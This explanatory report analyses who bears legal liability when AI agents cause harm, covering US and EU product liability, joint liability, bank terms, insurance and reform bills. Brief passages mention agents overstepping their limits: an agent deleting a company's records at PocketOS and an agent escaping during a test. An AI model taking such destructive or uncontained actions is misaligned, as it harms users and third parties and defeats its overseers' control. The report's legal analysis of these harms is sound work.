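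Herbosch's argument about foreseeability is strongest for systems with a narrow job. The warming model can make only a few kinds of mistake, and spoiled stock is the obvious result. Alice's assistant can use almost any website, so its possible harms are much harder to list. Herbosch accepts that more autonomous agents could cause unforeseeable categories of harm. Most of IMDA's group similarly thought that the common law could handle many cases but that claimants would face serious practical difficulties.

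The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that American courts probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault) under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

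Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts do not always need to know how an AI system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. A break-in by a booking assistant is just as plainly wrong, but a court cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the model developer or Company Y was careless.

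## Product liability when an agent chooses the components

A claimant who cannot show which company was careless may have a better chance with a product liability claim, which depends more on the product's condition than on anyone's conduct. The claim can still fail before a court considers how the AI agent chose its models, because the agent may not legally count as a product or the law may not compensate that kind of damage.

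### Is an agent a product in American law?

American product liability developed around physical goods. The 1998 *Restatement* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have refused to treat ideas as products. According to The Dispatch, courts declined to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the roleplaying game Dungeons & Dragons as products in lawsuits over a homicide and a suicide, because the claims arose from the games' content.

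In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), however, a Florida court treated a ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). A federal court in Florida applied the same distinction to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly fallen in love with a chatbot character. In May 2025, the court let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas or expressions within it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

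Other courts disagree. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two Californian rulings from 2023. One court dismissed a design claim because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product, while the other asked whether each function of a social media platform resembled a product. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", although OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. OpenAI has also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

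Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is weaker for an agent that acts, since a command to switch off a compressor does not express an idea to anyone. The warming estimate is harder to classify, and a developer whose model supplied only the words "six hours" could argue that the legal claim is about information.

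The case for calling an AI agent a service also depends on how the company supplies it. Herbosch finds that case strongest when the developer runs the system itself and charges for its output, because the developer may not have sold anything. Compared with a consultant whose agent answers one question for a fee, the firm that supplies the same energy agent to many warehouses looks more like a seller. Herbosch still expects courts to classify AI agents as products.

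### Software under the EU directive

EU legislation has settled much of this. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

Information is still not a product. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If the warehouse's agent had only told the manager that six hours without cooling was safe, its developer might rely on this ruling. That argument is much weaker when the software switches off the compressors itself.

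The new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still covers earlier products. A substantial modification after that date can bring an older agent under the new rules. It is less clear which rules apply when a new customer subscribes in 2027 to a hosted agent that has not changed since 2025.

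Member states have until the same day to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The deadline matters because a claimant cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. A claimant who still loses may be able to seek compensation from the state.

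### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes manufacturing, design and warning defects. Suppose the cold store is in the United States and the importer sues the system provider. The table shows how each kind of defect would apply to an agent that chose a warming model meant for frozen goods.

| Defect | Legal test | The importer's argument | The provider's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | The catalogue contained a model that the provider had meant to exclude | The agent worked as designed and made a poor choice |
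| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | The agent should have matched each model to the goods in the room | No design can prevent every wrong choice |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | Nobody told the warehouse that some models suited only frozen goods | The model's documentation stated this |

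Only the first test is truly strict. It would fit a run in which the provider approved version 3 of the warming model but a faulty installation loaded version 2, but it fits an ordinary bad choice poorly. The importer could argue that the provider intended the agent to choose suitable models, but that would make every mistake by an agent a manufacturing defect. Herbosch explains that the law does not treat errors caused by AI's inherent imperfection that way.

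The design claim is the most promising, because a rule that made the agent look up the goods first would have been a cheap alternative design. Herbosch notes that an alternative design can also include better human oversight or replace the AI altogether, for example with a simple timer that limits how long the compressors stay off. However, the alternative-design test resembles negligence, so a claimant who hoped to avoid arguing about reasonable precautions still has to.

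Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A manager who says "without letting any stock spoil" presumably expects the agent to find out what the stock is. But it is hard to say how much reliability people can reasonably expect from an imperfect system, and a developer can lower their expectations by describing the system's limits.

Warnings raise a new problem when software chooses the components, because a person may never read them. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use or oversee the product, but not necessarily the person it harms. In the cold store, the orchestrator selected the model, so a human might never have seen a note in the model's documentation. Even if the developer had warned the system provider, the provider could hardly claim to have warned the warehouse unless it had passed the limit on or built it into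 the catalogue.

### Training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data, or inadequate training more broadly, as a manufacturing defect, so that more errors fall under the strict rule. The argument depends on what counts as the "product". If the product includes the training process, the choice of data is part of the design. If the product is only the finished set of parameters and operations that turns inputs into outputs, bad data is like bad steel used in a factory. The developer would then be liable even if it took all possible care, which would give it a stronger reason to improve the model.

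The comparison works well for data that departs from the developer's specification. If someone had labelled 5,000 chilled pallets as frozen by mistake, the model would not be the one the developer meant to build. The comparison works less well if the developer deliberately collected few examples of chilled goods, because every copy of the model would then match a flawed plan. A court would also need a standard for "inadequate", which could bring back the question of what a reasonable developer would have done.

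The proposal might not help the salmon importer. A model trained on and sold for frozen pallets has adequate data, and the error was using it for fish. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way and that AI errors also have other causes. He suggests applying the alternative-design test more strictly as another route.

### One test in the EU

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive uses this test for all defects rather than dividing them into three kinds. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to learn after release, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. The last factor is relevant to an agent that depends on other companies' models.

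The recitals, which explain the directive's provisions, go further than American law on two points. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a provider could not avoid liability by listing everything its agent might do. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm it causes. The claimant must still show, with the help of the directive's presumptions, that the product was less safe than people could expect, so not every bad result is a defect.

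A manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew. If a model for frozen goods misjudges fish, the system provider would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered this. Member states may exclude this defence for particular types of product.

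### When the maker of a part is liable

In American law, the company that assembles a product is liable for its defects even when the fault lies in a part it bought. Under the *Restatement*, the supplier of the part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. A company that sells a pump with no defects is not liable merely because a customer builds it into a dangerous machine.

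Google remained a defendant in the *Garcia* case because of the rule on participation. The mother alleged that the model behind the chatbot originated at Google, and that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google denied having created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Goldman worries that the court's reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies build on its model. But the court relied on allegations of considerable involvement, and a developer that only sells access to a general model could argue that its case is different.

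The developer of the warming model would therefore probably not be liable for the salmon. Its model worked for frozen goods, and it had no part in designing the energy agent. The result is similar under EU law, where a component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the whole product defective. It also has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product.

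### Parts that were listed, connected or found

Srinivasan points out that the component-parts rule assumes a fixed set of parts chosen in advance. If an orchestrator selects another company's agent during a run, a court has to decide whether the orchestrator's developer is still the assembler. The answer depends largely on how the selected agent entered the run.

| How the part entered | American law | EU directive |
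|---|---|---|
| The system provider listed it | The provider is the assembler | The part is within the provider's control |
| The user connected it | The provider is usually not liable for the part's own defects | The part is outside the provider's control, unless the provider consented to it or presented it as part of the product |
| The agent found it | Unsettled | Unsettled, and depends on whether the provider consented |

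Srinivasan's objection is weak when the orchestrator chooses a model from the provider's catalogue. The provider drew up the catalogue and built the orchestrator, so it cannot attribute the choice to someone else. Similarly, a car maker that approves tyres from three suppliers is still the assembler, whichever tyres a particular car receives.

Now suppose the warehouse connected a refrigeration consultant's agent through a general-purpose connector. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a part merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. If the consultant's agent was defective, a claimant would have to pursue the consultant. But the provider would be liable if it presented the consultant's agent as part of its own product. In the recitals' example, the maker of a smart television advertised with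 a video app is liable for the app's defects, even though the buyer must download the app from another company.

An agent that searches a registry and finds the consultant on its own falls between these examples. The provider can argue that it only made the connection possible. The claimant can reply that the provider built software to find and use outside agents, which goes further than letting the customer connect one. The claimant's argument is stronger, at least when the provider advertises this ability as a selling point.

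In the American case *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold equipment for navy ships without the asbestos parts it needed, and the navy added them later. The Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that a manufacturer must warn users when its product requires a part, it has reason to know that the part will probably make the product dangerous, and users are unlikely to realise this. An agent that cannot work without outside tools resembles that equipment. The comparison is imperfect because the provider may not be able to name the consultant in advance, as the manufacturers could have named asbestos.

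A claimant can often avoid the question of whether the provider counts as the assembler. If the agent accepted a stranger's estimate without checking which goods it covered, the defect is in the orchestrator, which the provider did specify in advance. Srinivasan's gap matters when the orchestrator chose sensibly and the part still failed. Suppose the consultant's agent had an excellent record, stated that it covered chilled fish, and gave a wrong number because of a hidden fault. The energy agent's design might then be sound, and the provider's liability would depend on whether the law treats the provider as the assembler.

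### Manufacturers, importers and brand owners

Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable as a manufacturer even if another company built it. For example, a refrigeration company that renamed the energy agent "ColdSaver" could not avoid liability by referring an injured customer to the original developer. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a warehouse that built its agent in-house could be liable to a customer who fell ill from the salmon.

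If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer that placed the software on the EU market, or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. These rules depend on somebody having brought the product into the EU, but when a warehouse's agent finds a foreign company's agent during a run, there may be no importer or distributor. The claimant can still sue the foreign company, but may find it hard to enforce a judgment.

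When several of these companies are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

### Open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a university group publishes a free, open-source warming model, and the system provider builds it into the energy agent. If the model is defective, the injured customer can sue the provider but not the university. A provider that uses a free model to save money therefore bears the liability for it alone.

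The exemption leaves a larger gap when no company assembles the product. If a person downloads a free agent from volunteers and runs it at home, that person and anyone the agent injures may have no manufacturer to sue. They could still sue the supplier of a commercial model that the agent used, if that model was defective.

It is harder to tell whether the exemption for open-source software covers models that companies give away. Supplying software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software, is commercial. A company that publishes a model to attract customers for its paid services does neither directly, but it is hardly acting outside business. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that people are free to use and modify. Some developers publish a model's weights but keep the training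 data private or restrict how people may use the model, and a court would have to decide whether such a model qualifies as open source.

### What the directive does not compensate

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or loss of private data. The table applies these limits to harm that agents could cause.

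| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer falls ill from the salmon and misses work | Yes | Financial loss that follows from an injury counts |
| A home-heating agent lets the pipes freeze and ruins the floor | Yes | The floor is private property |
| An agent erases a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, for the cost of recovering them | The data is private |
| The importer's salmon spoils | No | The importer is a company, and the salmon is business property |
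| A hiring agent discriminates against an applicant | Not by itself | Discrimination is not a listed type of damage |
| An agent leaks a user's card details | Not by itself | Neither is a breach of privacy |

American law gives the importer more protection, because businesses can generally claim for physical damage to property other than the defective product itself, which would include the fish. But Herbosch notes that American product liability consistently excludes purely economic loss, which is also the directive's largest gap.

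Suppose a woman in Lyon gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay a plumber €900. The agent uses an unsuitable model to read the invoice and sends €9,000 to a stranger, who disappears. Although the agent may well be defective and the cause of the loss is obvious, she recovers nothing under the directive, because nobody was hurt and no property or data was destroyed. If the agent had ruined her €900 laptop, she could have claimed for that. Her bank may not help either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the resulting losses. She would need a claim in contract or negligence, which the directive leaves to national law.

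As a second example, suppose the deletion at PocketOS had happened in the EU and had been carried out by an agent released in 2027. Neither PocketOS nor the rental companies could claim under the directive, because they are not natural persons. A sole trader who rented out three cars could not claim for her booking records either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if she also used it privately. Nor does the directive cover purely financial losses, such as her lost weekend of business or the hotel room that a holidaymaker paid for but could not reach without a car. Dozens of people could therefore have lost money without any of them having a claim.

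## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

Several companies may be liable to a victim for the same loss. A court then has to decide how much the victim can collect from each, and the companies may later argue about how to divide the cost among themselves.

Suppose a warehouse's AI agent restarts an overheated compressor because electricity is cheap that hour. The compressor catches fire, and the fire destroys a neighbour's $1,000,000 stock of furniture. The neighbour sues in negligence, and the court finds three companies at fault. It assigns 20% of the responsibility to the model developer, 50% to the system provider and 30% to the warehouse company, as deployer. The system provider is insolvent and can pay nothing.

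### Several liability, joint liability and contribution

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the neighbour collects $200,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the warehouse, and bears the remaining $500,000 itself.

Under joint and several liability, each company owes the whole amount, although the neighbour can't collect more than $1,000,000 in total. A company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. The neighbour now gets everything, and the insolvent provider's half becomes a problem for the two solvent companies. If each can claim from the other only that company's own share, the missing half falls on whichever company the neighbour chose to collect from. Some legal systems avoid this by reallocating the missing half in proportion to the remaining shares, here 20 to 30:

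Developer: 200,000 + 500,000 × 20/50 = 400,000

Warehouse: 300,000 + 500,000 × 30/50 = 600,000

| Rule | Neighbour receives | Developer bears | Warehouse bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint, neighbour collects from the warehouse, no reallocation | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint, neighbour collects from the developer, no reallocation | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
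| Joint, with reallocation | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

English and Singapore law generally make such defendants jointly liable, but American states vary. Florida has largely abolished joint liability in negligence cases, so the neighbour would probably recover $500,000 there. California keeps it for economic losses such as burnt furniture, so the neighbour could recover the full amount.

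Joint liability can be hard on a company with a small share of the loss. If the provider goes bankrupt, the developer may pay two or three times its own share, even though it had nothing to do with the bankruptcy. But somebody has to bear the provider's half, and of the developer, the warehouse and the neighbour, only the neighbour did nothing wrong. The warehouse could also have checked the provider's finances before buying the agent. It is harder to expect such checks from a developer with thousands of customers.

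The percentages may be little better than guesses, because courts have no formula for comparing how careless each company was and how much it contributed to the harm. Srinivasan points out that without a record of what passed between agents, a court also has no evidence for dividing the fault. A wrong percentage mostly affects the companies under joint liability, but under several liability it also affects the victim. If the court gave 10% of the blame to an outside agent whose maker nobody could identify, the neighbour might lose that $100,000 too.

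### How contracts move the bill

Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss, so the party that finally pays may not be the one the court blamed most. In a disclaimer, a company rejects responsibility for certain outcomes, such as unexpected actions by an AI agent. A liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse somebody for claims that outsiders bring.

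Suppose now that the system provider is solvent and the neighbour collects the whole $1,000,000 from the warehouse. The warehouse recovers $200,000 from the developer. What it can recover from the provider depends on their contract.

| Clause in the contract | Developer bears | Provider bears | Warehouse bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Provider's liability capped at a year's fees of $60,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $740,000 |
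| Warehouse indemnifies provider | $200,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Provider indemnifies warehouse | $200,000 | $800,000 | $0 |

These figures hold only if the clauses are valid and cover this kind of claim. Courts often require clear wording before they let a company shift the cost of its own negligence to someone else.

None of these clauses reduces what the neighbour can claim, because the neighbour never agreed to them. If the neighbour collected everything from the provider, the cap would not help the provider. An indemnity also helps only if the company that gave it can pay. If the warehouse gave the indemnity and is bankrupt, the provider still owes the neighbour the money.

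Contracts can divide risk sensibly when both sides understand it. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. But IMDA's working group expected parties with more bargaining power to push liability down the chain whatever rule the law adopts.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose component was defective. Injured people can still sue the software company directly.

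### Terms for people who use agents

Consumers rarely negotiate liability terms. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for customers outside Europe, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, even if an agent had lost more.

Banks have also added their own terms. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses it causes. The same day, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents. He called letting in just any agent "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'*. The bank would hardly need the warning if the block always worked, but Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed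 what an agent does in an account.

Other banks followed in November. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked. PNC and Citizens changed their terms too. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that Bank of America has also warned customers.

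Wells Fargo has the clearest published wording, in new terms that took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer, as it deems an agent's instructions authorised by the customer "without further verification" and says use of an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). This applies even if an attacker has manipulated the agent with hidden instructions. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must tell the bank and keep proof that they did so.

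The banks' argument is reasonable, because the customer chose the agent and the bank can't see what the customer told it to do. But the bank can see the payment, and could hold a large or unusual one until the customer confirms it. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is restricting agents while it works out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

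The banks also have commercial reasons to discourage outside agents. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that some of the same banks are building their own AI assistants.

### Limits on these terms

American banks cannot contract out of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act for personal accounts. If a customer promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer, the Act usually limits the customer's loss to $50. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave account access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that access.

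Suppose an American customer gives an agent her login to pay a $900 bill, and it sends $9,000. The bank can argue that she supplied the access, so she may have to bear the loss. She has a better case if a hacker took over the agent, because she never gave the hacker access. A clause making her bear that loss could conflict with the Act. According to Faisal, Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", which would preserve her rights under the Act. These protections do not cover business accounts, so a small company would be worse off than she is if a hacker took over its agent.

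California is examining whether major banks are unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Elsewhere, the limits depend on the kind of loss. In Singapore, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only as far as is reasonable. EU consumer law lets courts disregard a standard term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. ActuIA notes that under the new product liability rules, a manufacturer cannot use any contract clause against the victim. Those rules do not cover purely financial loss, so they do not help somebody whose agent sent money to a stranger.

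### What insurance covers

Insurance matters most when the liable company cannot pay. A company's general liability policy usually covers damage to outsiders' property, which could include the neighbour's furniture. It normally excludes goods in the policyholder's own care, so the warehouse would need separate cover for a customer's salmon. It also rarely covers purely financial losses or lost data. Professional and cyber policies can fill some of these gaps.

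Some insurers are now excluding AI-related losses. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. For professional and directors' liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Most agents run on a generative model, so if an agent restarted the compressor and caused a fire, an insurer with such an exclusion might refuse to pay, even though it would have covered the fire if an employee had restarted the compressor.

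Specialised policies come with conditions. Armilla, which began selling AI cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a system before insuring it. It can pay when performance falls well below the assessed level, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against a standard it helped to create and ties insurance to the result. Both approaches give a company a reason to test its agent. They suit a pinned model better than a router like Microsoft's, whose list of models keeps growing, because the router may have changed since the insurer assessed it.

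Demand for insurance against AI risks is easier to document than sales. In a 2025 survey of about 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, more than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks. This is weak evidence of how many would buy a policy at the price and on the conditions insurers offer.

Insurers have a particular reason for caution, which is that many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 warehouses, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 fire:

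1,000 × 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000,000

If the fires are independent, the insurer should expect about five a year, and more than twelve only about once in 500 years. Suppose instead that all the fires come from one faulty model update, which happens once in 200 years and affects every warehouse. The average yearly loss is still $5 million, but the insurer must pay $1 billion at once. An insurer could reduce this risk by covering companies that use different models, or by capping what it pays for any one faulty update.

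### Five proposals for reform

Each of these proposals would change who pays or who has to prove what. The table assumes that no other rule changes.

| Proposal | Compensation | Incentive for care | Cost of litigation | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability shared by a defined group | Good if one member can pay | Strong for companies with assets | Low for the victim, high within the group | One may face the whole bill |
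| One party pays first and recovers later | Fast if that party is solvent | Depends on recovery from the others | Moves to the later dispute | Harsh if the payer is small |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | Better odds, but the developer can rebut it | Rewards good records | Less for the victim to prove | Heavy for a small developer |
| Liability graded by autonomy | Depends on the level | Rewards approval points | Disputes over the level | May deter small makers of autonomous agents |
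| Compulsory insurance | Good up to the policy limit | Depends on premiums and conditions | Lowest for the victim | Premiums, or refusal of cover |

IMDA's group discussed making the model developer, system provider and deployer strictly liable together. The person harmed could claim from any of them, and the three would then divide the compensation according to how much control each had. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, people who bring something dangerous onto their land are liable if it escapes, even if they were careful. Other members were reluctant to class agents as dangerous.

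Strict liability makes careful and careless companies pay alike after an accident, but careful companies should have fewer accidents. Suppose a $20,000 safeguard would cut the yearly risk of the $1,000,000 fire from 5% to 1%:

0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000

A company that expects to pay for the fire has a good reason to buy the safeguard, but a provider with only $200,000 to lose has less reason, because the safeguard saves it just $8,000 a year. Strict liability therefore works least well on companies with few assets. It could also lead to open-ended claims, because one agent's error can affect many people, and companies might stay out of the market as a result. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to consumers, capping the amount, or counting only losses one or two steps away from the agent. For example, damage to the neighbour's furniture might be one step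 away, and a shop's lost sales of that furniture might be two.

The group also discussed having one party pay the victim first and recover from the others later. The victim would then not have to wait for disputes over contribution, which could take years because of the technical evidence. Choosing who pays first is difficult. Lawmakers could pick the richest company, but if that is the model developer, it may end up bearing $700,000 of the neighbour's loss while being 20% at fault, as the earlier table showed. The warehouse is easier for the neighbour to find but may not have the money. The system provider is a reasonable compromise for a finished product, although in this example it went bankrupt.

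Srinivasan suggests, as one option, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. This would give the developer, which decides what the orchestrator records, a strong reason to keep evidence of what other companies' agents did. But the developer can't produce records that another company never made. If the protocol hides the remote agent's workings, the developer might have to pay for another company's mistake because it couldn't prove whose mistake it was. Srinivasan's separate proposal to make companies log every handoff would reduce this problem, so a legislature that adopts the presumption should probably require logging too.

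*AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, proposes dividing liability between users and developers according to five levels of agent autonomy. Users would carry most of the liability for closely supervised agents with narrow tasks, and developers would carry more as users lose control. Interface groups the model developer and the builder of the surrounding software together as developers. A company could lower its risk by adding approval points, for example before payments.

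Real agents are hard to assign to a level. The cold-store agent's narrow job suggests a low level, but it chooses when and how to act while nobody is watching, which suggests a high one. Interface itself is inconsistent about level 3. It says responsibility starts to shift to developers at that level, but elsewhere it groups level 3 with the agents whose users are in charge. Having less control could also encourage users to run very autonomous agents carelessly, so Interface would keep a duty on users to choose and oversee their agents with care.

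Interface also recommends specialised insurance, modelled on the British law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim of an accident that the car caused while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If a similar scheme covered the warehouse, the insurer would pay the neighbour its $1,000,000 and then have to try to recover the money from the bankrupt provider.

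Agents are harder to insure this way than cars. Britain authorises self-driving vehicles before they can use the roads, while anyone can download an agent and give it a new task every day. Britain's scheme was also untested when Interface wrote in April 2025, because self-driving cars were not yet in use there. If insurance is compulsory, insurers can keep a small company out of business by refusing to cover it. Compulsory insurance seems most practical for agents that control machinery or vehicles, where an inspector can find the deployer and insurers already understand losses such as fires. It would be much harder to enforce for a personal assistant running on someone's laptop.

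### The European Parliament's dispute

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Liability would still have depended on fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. This could have helped businesses like the furniture company, which the new product liability rules do not cover.

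On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. The Socialists and Greens called for new legislation, and the centre-right opposed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger. When a charger explodes, she said, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants an act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken the same position on autonomous agents at a summit the week before (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

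The AI Act lets regulators request information from companies and fine them, but fines go to the state, so a company whose systems an escaped agent damaged during a test would still have to sue for compensation under national law. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because EU law already makes the maker of a defective AI product liable to an injured consumer, much as it does the maker of the charger. The gaps are in financial losses, business losses and harm from models that nobody has put on the market.

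The disagreement does not exactly follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in an interview that Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, is among those who see gaps in the law. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

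### American bills

California's AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not divide the loss among several defendants. Two US Senate bills would affect that division in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A liability cap like the $240 one could then be unenforceable even if the customer had accepted it.

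Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect AI developers from many civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. Developers could still be sued for reckless conduct. If a protected developer were 20% at fault, that 20% of the loss would fall on the professional, any other defendant or the victim, depending on the state's rule on joint liability.

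Rhode Island's legislature considered but did not adopt a stricter bill in 2025. The bill would have made developers of some advanced models strictly liable to people who were not using the model, when its conduct would have counted as negligence or another wrong if a human had done the same thing. The furniture company is the kind of victim the bill was meant to protect, because it did not help choose the agent and had no contract with anyone who did.

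Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
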